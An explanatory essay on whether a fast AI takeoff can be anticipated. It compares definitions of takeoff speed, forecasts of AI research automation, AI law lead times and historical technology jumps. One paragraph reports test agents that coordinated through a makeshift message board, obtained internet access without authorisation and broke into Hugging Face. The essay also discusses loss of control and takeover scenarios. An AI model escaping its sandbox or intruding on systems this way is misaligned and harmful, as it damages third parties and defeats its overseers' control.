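# Can a fast AI takeoff be anticipated?

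## What an AI takeoff is, and four ways to be surprised by one

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that helps people with cognitive work to AI that far exceeds them at it. Partway through this transition, AI becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. It later becomes superintelligence, which outperforms humans by a wide margin at nearly all of that work. In a fast takeoff, years of progress at today's pace happen within months or less. The most plausible cause would be AI systems taking over the research that improves AI. No takeoff has yet been completed, so all estimates of its speed rest on theory or extrapolated trends.

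### How AI improves, and how people measure it

Developers build today's leading AI systems by training models, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer changes these numbers step by step until the model's outputs fit a body of text, code and other data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A developer can get a better model by using more compute or better software, meaning better training methods. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson multiplied training compute by the efficiency of the software and called the product effective compute. If 2025 training methods need a tenth of the operations that 2020 methods needed for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten operations in 2020.

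A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks let researchers compare models, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a high score does not guarantee useful work. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

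One measure, the time horizon, is easier to relate to ordinary work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three since 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to a little over three hours in a year at the older pace, and to sixteen at the newer one.

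AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It can be complete or partial, as when a researcher designs an experiment and an AI system writes the code. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

### Good's argument

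The idea that such a loop could run away is much older than the systems that now make it a practical matter. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) set it out in an essay that dates from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first such machine.

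Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the passage often leave out the condition. Gizmodo, for example, ends the quotation just before it.

Good's argument includes no timescale. He began with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so he left out the years in which AI does part of the research and people do the rest, when a warning would be most useful. The ability to design a better machine also doesn't determine how long the next design takes or how much it gains. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process could fade. Researchers now use "intelligence explosion" more specifically to mean a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI research automation. Whether the feedback would outpace the growing difficulty of the research is an empirical question,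 and Good did not have the data to answer it.

### Four definitions of speed

Writers who agree that a takeoff will be "slow" may expect quite different things. Matthew Barnett compiled the catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after he asked people who argued for a fast or slow takeoff to be specific and found that they often meant something he had not expected.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he classed a takeoff as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories reflect how much people could do in the time available. In decades they can build institutions, but in a few hours they can do almost nothing that they have not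 prepared. The difficulty with this definition is that no single day will mark the arrival of human-level AI, because AI systems already beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that uses economic output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the current rate, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for precedents for a fast takeoff, meaning periods in which output doubled without having earlier doubled in a span up to four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture,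 where the records are sparse. A fast takeoff would be the first such doubling in about five thousand years.

A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense can still look abrupt. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and the model starts four years before AI output matches it, total output in successive years is 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Output almost doubled over the previous four years from AI alone, and ordinary growth in human output would supply the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet annual growth rises from about 2 per cent to 100 per cent in five years.

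Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as the number of years from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. He wanted a measure that did not depend on how quickly businesses adopted AI, because AI could advance explosively while bottlenecks held the economy back. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed to replace the human workers. Davidson conceded that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary, but he chose it because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the world.

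His simulations gave a median takeoff of about three years. In a tenth of them it took less than ten months, and in another tenth more than twelve years. He also estimated that Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, would last less than a year. The same forecast can therefore give a takeoff of about three years or of less than one, depending on which interval is measured. His measure is hard to use in practice because nobody can reliably tell what share of cognitive tasks AI could automate, and the economy keeps creating new ones.

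Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The definition doesn't require a threshold for human-level AI or a list of tasks, but it does require a baseline rate of progress, and that rate has changed. By METR's measure, progress since 2024 has been more than twice as fast as before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that making their definition precise enough to measure remains future work.

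An imagined trajectory shows how far the definitions diverge. In year 0, AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. Progress continues at a steady pace, and the share reaches 100 per cent at the end of year 8. AI companies then hand their research to the new systems and, in the next six months, make as much progress as they would have made in five years at the earlier pace. By the end of those six months, AI is superintelligent. The economy takes longer to speed up, because factories, permits and supply chains take time. World output doubles between the start of year 9 and the end of year 12, growing by 19 per cent a year, and first doubles within a single year in year 15.

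| Definition | Reading of the trajectory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Six months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling by the end of year 12, the first one-year doubling in year 15 | Slow |
| Davidson | Eight years from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | Slow: longer than about four-fifths of his simulations |
| Chan and colleagues | Five years of progress in six months | Fast |

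Capability takeoff is how quickly AI abilities improve, whatever use people make of them, while impact takeoff is how quickly AI changes the economy, security and politics. Christiano's test measures impact and the other three measure capability. An economist who watched only world output would see nothing unusual until AI was already superintelligent. The comparison of rates used by Chan and colleagues is the best of the four for early warning, because it measures the acceleration directly and can apply before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

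### When, how fast and how smooth

A forecast of a takeoff has to cover when it starts, how fast it runs and how smooth it is. The start date depends on the chosen marker, which might be Davidson's 20 per cent or what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which an AI system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Smoothness depends on whether ability climbs in many small steps or includes a discontinuity, a single step that equals many years of progress at the earlier trend.

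A takeoff can be smooth and still be fast, though people tend to hear "no sudden jump" as "plenty of time". Davidson's model assumes that capabilities rise continuously with research effort, yet a tenth of its simulations go from 20 to 100 per cent in under ten months. A sudden jump could also leave plenty of time to adjust afterwards, if one discovery brought five years' worth of AI progress in a week and AI then went back to improving at the old rate.

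The date and the speed are easier to tell apart, but they are linked. If AGI turns out to be easy to build, it will come early, and the climb from 20 to 100 per cent will probably be short, since it can't be longer than the whole remaining distance to AGI. Developers could also make the climb quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, which is harder once they already use most of the chips. In the Open Philanthropy model, an early takeoff therefore tends to be a fast one. A government that expected AGI in 2045 but now sees it coming in 2030 has reason to expect a faster takeoff too.

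### Four kinds of surprise

The most familiar surprise is about the date: the takeoff begins years earlier or later than people planned for. Even if they get the date right, the speed can surprise them, because events they expected to take a decade could happen within a few months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes the problem to institutions, which are designed for much slower change and would have no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

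The third kind of surprise is the order in which capabilities arrive, which may be unexpected even if overall progress matches the forecast. Chan and colleagues warn that models with strong biological skills could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. The order can also help. If AI becomes superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, society sees what superhuman AI can do and has some time to respond.

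In the fourth kind of surprise, people know what AI can do but misjudge what will follow from it. In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but the agents set up a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was looking for hacking ability, so finding it can hardly have been the surprise, but the test was not designed for the agents to coordinate or choose a real target.

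Two invented cases show whether these distinctions matter. In the first, a government forecasts in 2027 that AGI will arrive at the end of 2032, and it does. The government has planned for ten years of adjustment: a commission will report at the end of 2033, trial retraining schemes will open in 2035, and new tax and benefit rules will apply from 2042. In the first half of 2033, automated research compresses five years of AI progress into six months. The commission's report describes systems that companies have already replaced, and the retraining schemes prepare people for jobs that AI can already do. A better forecast of the date would not have helped. The government needed an estimate of how fast AI would improve after AGI arrived, or at least a plan with steps it could bring forward.

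In the second case, a health ministry correctly predicts both the date and the speed. It expects AI to become superb at designing vaccines before it can help anyone design a dangerous virus, and it spends its budget accordingly. The abilities arrive in the opposite order, which surprises the ministry. Suppose instead that vaccine design does come first. An outbreak begins and AI produces a promising design within a day, but manufacturers and clinics need most of a year to make the vaccine and give it to people, while the virus spreads by itself. Here the ministry is right about the date, the speed and the order, but wrong about the consequences, because it assumed that design was the slow part of the work.

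The four kinds of surprise are distinct, but they can overlap. The government's error about speed also gave it wrong expectations about consequences, namely jobs and public revenue. A surprise of the fourth kind is worth counting separately only if it would remain after the other three were corrected, as the ministry's second mistake would. This matters for deciding what to study, because better forecasts of AI could reduce the first three kinds of surprise, but reducing the fourth depends just as much on knowledge of factories, courts, armies and labour markets.

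### Foreseeing and detecting

Foreseeing a takeoff means having good grounds, before it begins, to expect it at roughly a certain time and speed. Detecting one means recognising from observations that it has begun. Either can happen without the other. Seismologists cannot predict the day of an earthquake, but their instruments register the first tremors and can send an alert before the stronger shaking arrives. Conversely, a government could correctly expect an intelligence explosion within five years but miss its start because it happens inside a company that reports nothing.

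Judging whether an explosion is likely and detecting its onset call for different evidence. Chan and colleagues want companies to report data for both. The data for judging likelihood includes how strongly added research effort improves AI, and how much shortages of compute or tasks that resist automation slow progress. The data for detecting the onset is the fraction of research contributions that comes from AI systems and how quickly efficiency is improving. Much of this data exists only within the companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them.

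Foresight can be useful even when it is vague. Davidson's range of ten months to twelve years is too wide to schedule anything by, but it shows that a plan that needs twelve years is risky. Detection has to be prompt, because an annual statistic might pick up a ten-month takeoff only once, and possibly after it is over. Even a prompt signal is not enough if the protective measure takes longer to put in place than the time that remains.

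### Where matters stand in late 2026

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that an intelligence explosion had not begun. They thought the productivity gains from automating AI research were still below the level needed to trigger one, though newer systems were probably approaching it. At that level, AI can keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute, which is a necessary condition for an explosion driven by software alone. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and the best complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. But GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, still cannot solve some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff can. If the faster trend in time horizons since 2024 continues, AI could carry out research projects of several months by mid-2028, though Chan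 and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative. Some of them work for these companies, which gives them an unusually close view of the evidence and a commercial interest in how others interpret it. Outsiders can check only the incomplete figures that the companies choose to publish.

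## The argument that societies cannot afford to be surprised

A surprise takeoff is worse than an expected one only if people would have used the extra notice. The case for trying to anticipate a takeoff therefore depends on how warning time compares with lead time. Warning time is the period between a credible signal of a takeoff and when it is too late to act. Lead time is how long a protective measure takes to work once someone decides to take it. If a government gets one year of warning and needs three years to build vaccine plants, it has to start at least two years before the signal.

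Most of the case comes from two papers, one by Chan and colleagues and the other Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote in 2025. Neither paper sets the argument out step by step, but it needs five premises:

1. A fast takeoff could have large effects that are hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold this, and so do Chan and colleagues, who warn that people could lose control of AI systems and that checks on power could erode.
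2. Some protective measures have a lead time longer than the warning time that the start of a takeoff would give. Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about treaties and the training of officials.
3. People cannot leave all of these measures to later, more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a whole section of their paper to this premise.
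4. Without study, the warning would be short or people would not believe it. Chan and colleagues point out that companies could automate much of their research out of public view. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that few decision-makers expect an intelligence explosion.
5. Study can lengthen the warning or help people to use it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard indicators, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want agreement in advance on what will count as the start.

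Premises 1 to 3 are enough to justify starting the slowest measures early. Premises 4 and 5 add a reason to study the takeoff itself, so a critic who rejects that study can still agree that the measures should start early.

### A century in a decade

To show why premise 1 matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. If politics speeds up by the same factor, the Second World War begins and ends within about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the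 decision had been made within 24 hours, it would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

The missile crisis is a vivid but slightly misleading example, because if everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this and offer a second version, in which technology advances as it really did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to what they expect from AI, which would speed up technology but not people. A crisis might still last 13 days in such a world, but governments would have much less time between crises and less time to find out what the latest weapons can do.

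"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that advanced AI will more likely than not bring about, in ten years, roughly the progress the world would otherwise make by 2125. In the paper's simple model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Even its conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which still leaves a wide margin. But that allowance is a guess, and more research effort does not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. The estimate is more convincing for mathematics and computer science, which the paper expects to speed up most, than for medicine.

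Fast effects are not always hard to undo, so that part of the premise needs separate support, and the best support concerns power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. The group would then control the more capable AI that might otherwise have helped restore the balance of power. They also cite Russia, which grew from a regional tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times as large by 1900, partly through better weapons. Its rivals later caught up in technology, but Russia kept enough land to remain powerful today. Similarly, a country that was first to reach valuable resources in space could turn a brief technical lead into a lasting one.

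There is also historical evidence against this argument. Colonial empires looked permanent in 1925, yet most had gone within fifty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the last century, despite its disasters, left the world richer and with fewer people in poverty. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Slower technological progress would weaken the premise but not remove it, since a cyberattack or a seizure of power could happen before any new factories are built.

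### How long three AI laws took

Laws are a convenient test of premise 2 because legislatures publish the dates. The first formal proposal is the nearest public equivalent of the decision to act, and a law starts to work when its duties apply.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025. The duties most relevant to takeoff, those for developers of general-purpose models, applied from August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. Most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI start later.

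New York was quicker with its RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most advanced models. Legislators proposed the act on 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The legislature then amended the act through a bill introduced in January 2026 and signed in March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, almost 22 months after the first proposal.

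It is less clear when Illinois began. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* dates the bill to January 2025, but it then contained only technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Senator Mary Edly-Allen amended the bill on 11 May 2026, replacing the whole text with an AI safety act (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). She had filed a separate bill with the same title, SB 3312, on 3 February (PolicyRisk, *Illinois SB3312*), so February is the fairer starting point. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers start in January 2027, and large developers must have a safety framework and undergo audits from January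 2028.

Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold in about 17 months once AI fully automates AI research. The estimate holds only if the returns to added research effort continue to match the central historical estimates and no other bottleneck appears. On their figures, AI software would improve as much in those 17 months as in nearly three and a half years at the starting pace. If the pace then stayed at tenfold, each further month would bring as much improvement as ten months at the starting pace.

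For each of the three laws, the table shows how much AI software would progress during the lead time if a legislature proposed the law on the day AI research became fully automated.

| Law and duty | First proposal | Duty applies | Lead time | Software progress meanwhile, in years at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure | February 2026 | January 2027 | 11 months | 1.2 |
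| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 7.5 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | February 2026 | January 2028 | 23 months | 8.4 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | 32 |

The last row extends the estimate too far to be trusted, since software would probably reach physical limits long before then. It is more useful to compare 11 months with 22. Doubling the lead time multiplies the progress made in that time by about six, because most of the acceleration comes late.

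Legislators can move faster than these dates suggest. Illinois took only eight weeks to go from the May amendment to the governor's signature. Much of the delay after a signature is also deliberate. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it gives developers time to build compliance programmes. In an emergency a legislature could make the duties apply at once, but there would still be a shortage of experienced auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure that the audits require. Premise 2 therefore depends less on how quickly politicians vote than on how quickly people can train, recruit and build. Politics can also undo state laws. Axios reported that a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE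 Act, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to override state AI laws.

Governments can also propose laws before full automation. Suppose New York had a convincing signal a year earlier and proposed its law then. On the day of full automation, the law would be only 10 months from taking effect, and AI software would make about one more year's worth of progress in that time instead of seven and a half. An extra year of warning before the acceleration is therefore worth much more than a year's ordinary progress, which is the main reason to care about premises 4 and 5.

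### What people can leave to later AI

An obvious objection to premise 3 is that future AI will help people adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a version common among people who expect superintelligence. In this version, a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, will take over and make other preparations pointless, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today. The only thing to prepare now would therefore be alignment. Chan and colleagues accept part of the objection. They think AI could speed up safety research, and that protection could keep pace with the threats in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity.

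MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, it will quickly dwarf what chemists contribute today by searching for new drugs by hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, since they expect it to come late in the process. To decide what to work on now, they ask whether a problem, or the best opportunity to deal with it, will arrive before AI that can help, and whether work done now would bring that help sooner, improve it or make it available to more people.

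A seizure of power fails the test because it could happen early, when AI is good enough to help the plotters but not yet to protect everyone else. Rules for autonomous weapons fail it because governments are setting the norms now, and those norms may affect how many armed drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

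Other opportunities close because people learn who is going to win. Suppose the United States and China each fear losing a race to superintelligence. Today both might sign a treaty that obliges the winner to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has little reason to sign, and no later AI, however capable, can restore the uncertainty that made the bargain attractive to both. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such a promise binding would be very difficult.

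Even when AI can help, the people who need it may not be using it. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that an American or British civil servant in a sensitive area could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Procurement rules and security checks take time to change. Ministers may also distrust correct advice from AI because it is unwelcome, as they already do with human experts. A government that deals with these obstacles early could have AI advice some months sooner, which could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

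The test is sensible, but applying it requires a forecast of the order in which AI abilities will arrive. Someone who expects useful AI negotiators before dangerous AI weapons will postpone more than someone who expects the reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that superintelligence would not necessarily make treaties much faster to negotiate, but elsewhere they say that AI diplomats could broker agreements between rivals that are otherwise out of reach. Both could be true, but it is then unclear how much diplomacy has to happen in advance. The premise still holds because it is only that some measures cannot wait, and the bargain between uncertain rivals is a good example of such a measure.

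### Recognising the signal

The worry behind premise 4 is partly about secrecy and partly about how people react to gradual change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the second problem to boiling a frog. If each new AI system is only modestly better than the last, no single release persuades everyone that something serious is happening, and people use up the time they had to respond by arguing about whether it has begun.

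They propose an agreed trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off a prepared response. Their example is the point at which AI has automated 50 per cent of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Recent figures from Anthropic, which Chan and colleagues report, show why the wording matters. By May 2026 AI systems were writing over 80 per cent of the company's approved code. In August they were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Either measure could be used for the 50 per cent threshold, but a trigger based on code would already have been met, while one based on this kind of independent work would not.

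The second figure rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent five months later. At that rate, it could pass 50 per cent well before the next annual report, so an agreement would also have to settle how often companies measure it and who checks their measurements.

Disbelief is probably a smaller problem than it was when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. Since March 2025, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and researchers at leading AI companies have put their names to the warning by Chan and colleagues. But the shortage of data remains. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI use inside the companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

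Premise 5 is the least certain. Even if companies reported everything, the numbers might still be ambiguous until the acceleration was well under way. But the case for study does not require a precise forecast, since the benefit in the New York example came entirely from starting a year earlier.

### Acting on thin evidence

An earlier warning usually comes with weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait, they may be too late to protect anyone. The risk of acting too early is an objection to premise 5, because study might lengthen the warning only by making false alarms more common.

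False alarms could do harm. A government that restricted AI research for no good reason would delay medical treatments and other benefits. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse badly drafted rules to slow research at every company except one that it favoured. A false alarm would also make the next warning harder to believe, which would worsen the problem in premise 4.

Chan and colleagues reply that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. This works because preparing a measure can cost much less than activating it. For example, an emergency plan for pausing automated AI research in data centres might cost 1 unit to draft and rehearse and 50 to activate, and activating it in time might prevent a loss of 500. Activation would be worthwhile only if the chance of that loss were above 10 per cent. Preparation would be worthwhile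 at a chance of little more than 0.2 per cent, because it costs so little and allows the government to activate the plan later. A government that put the chance at 2 per cent should therefore prepare the plan but not yet activate it.

The numbers are invented. The reply is also weaker when preparing is hard to separate from acting. A country can't rehearse a treaty by itself, and rivals may treat the negotiations as a sign of its intentions. Emergency powers can be abused as soon as they exist. For measures like these, the dilemma remains, and only better evidence reduces it.

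### Whether the speed matters

Some measures are worth taking however fast a takeoff is. Chan and colleagues recommend better medical countermeasures against biological threats, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to become familiar with AI advice. A government could start on such measures now without estimating how long a takeoff will last. This objection also counts against premise 5, since studying takeoff speed cannot improve a decision that would be the same whatever the study found. The objection also matters to people who are reassured by the prospect of a slow takeoff, because if a takeoff lasts ten years and the necessary safety research needs eleven, the research will still be late.

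The objection succeeds for measures that are useful at any speed and that governments can take all at once. It fails when governments have to choose what to do first, or when a measure helps at one speed and does harm at another. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss one such measure, bringing forward the start of the intelligence explosion. If researchers find more of the available software improvements now, automated researchers will have fewer left to find in a rush, and the fastest period will be less extreme. This could be worthwhile if the takeoff would otherwise last six months. If the takeoff would take ten years anyway, the policy would use up preparation time and gain very little. Nobody can decide whether to adopt it without some estimate of the speed.

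Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think the speed is unimportant. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly. Their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They accept that the effects would be impossible to undo, but they reject the part of premise 1 that connects the harm to a fast takeoff.

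Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think that the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon. Human brains grew gradually and look much like chimpanzee brains, except that they are three or four times the size, yet only humans have travelled to the moon. AI might cross a comparable threshold, and nobody knows where it would be. Anyone who waits until AI is slightly better than people at every mental task may then have very little time left. The comparison with chimpanzees is a single case and doesn't show how close AI is to any threshold. But it is enough to make it risky to assume that there will be plenty of time after the danger becomes obvious, and their argument for urgency depends only on that risk.

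Their claim that the speed of takeoff does not affect the outcome is harder to accept. It would be true if no realistic amount of extra time could help researchers make superintelligence safe or help governments agree not to build it. But the European Union took more than four years to bring its duties for general-purpose models into force, and a worldwide agreement would probably be harder to reach. Governments would have some chance of concluding one during a ten-year takeoff, but almost none during a ten-month one.

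## Sudden jumps and smooth trends

People have ten years to act during a ten-year takeoff only if they notice when it begins. They would probably notice sooner if AI approached takeoff along a steady trend than if it got there in a sudden jump, because people can extrapolate even a very fast trend. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every three months or so, it should grow from one hour to a working month in a little under two years. If a single new model made that whole climb at once, people could not have predicted it from the earlier data points.

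*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, also separates a jump around human-level AI from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. It describes several ways to get a jump without any feedback. The first human-level AI might need so little computing power that its owners could start a huge number of copies at once on existing chips. A system might also be useless until its last part is in place. For example, a copy of a human brain that is 99 per cent complete would presumably have far less than 99 per cent of a brain's abilities. Or only one or two breakthroughs might remain, in which case each would cover much of the remaining distance, whereas no single one would matter much if a hundred remain. Nobody knows how many remain, and the project had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough.

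### How often technologies jump

Other technologies offer a rough guide to how common sudden jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected likely examples, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and looked for historical data on a relevant measure. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years early the progress had arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

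| | All jumps over ten years | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest of the ten events in the last column. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

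Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 per cent, but that is an upper limit for technology in general because AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that it was deliberately looking for jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and assumes that a third of those discontinuities would pass the stricter test, which gives 8 per cent. A commenter on the post suspects that even this is too high.

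Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that trends in the AI Impacts data had, on average, only about one large, robust jump per thousand years, but that such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. The second figure is more useful here because the question is whether a particular level of ability, such as AGI, will be reached during a jump, which does not depend on how many years pass beforehand without one.

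The sample included two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition. Neither contained a jump of more than ten years, but this offers limited reassurance. For image recognition, the earlier trend consisted of only two years of competition results. Ten years is also a high threshold in a field that moves quickly, and a much smaller jump could overwhelm every plan without being counted. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, a ten-year jump in the time horizon would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that need some 70 years of full-time work.

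A jump in a trend can be a warning that faster progress will follow. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

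### Jumps that another chart would have shown

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which cut the time needed to send a bomb from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. On a chart of transatlantic speeds, this jump equals roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so slower rockets never appeared on the chart, however quickly they were improving. Grace points out that anyone who plotted the speed of rockets separately could have predicted the jump.

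How sudden a jump looks also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But a hyperbola, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising, fitted the Royal Navy's largest ships better, and by that standard the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Extending the hyperbola would still have given a poor forecast, because it reaches infinite size by the late 1860s, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

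### Would weaker AI change the world first?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI will give this sort of notice. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a jump before it.

Christiano argued in 2018 that because developers are trying to make AI useful, someone will build a slightly worse system and put it to work before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have spent half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and earned extraordinary profits in the meantime. The economy would therefore already be in upheaval when the most powerful systems arrived, and that upheaval would be an unmistakable warning.

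Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a forerunner can contain 95 per cent of the technology but have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. He also expected laws and habits to hold back weaker AI, so that world output could stay on trend until very late.

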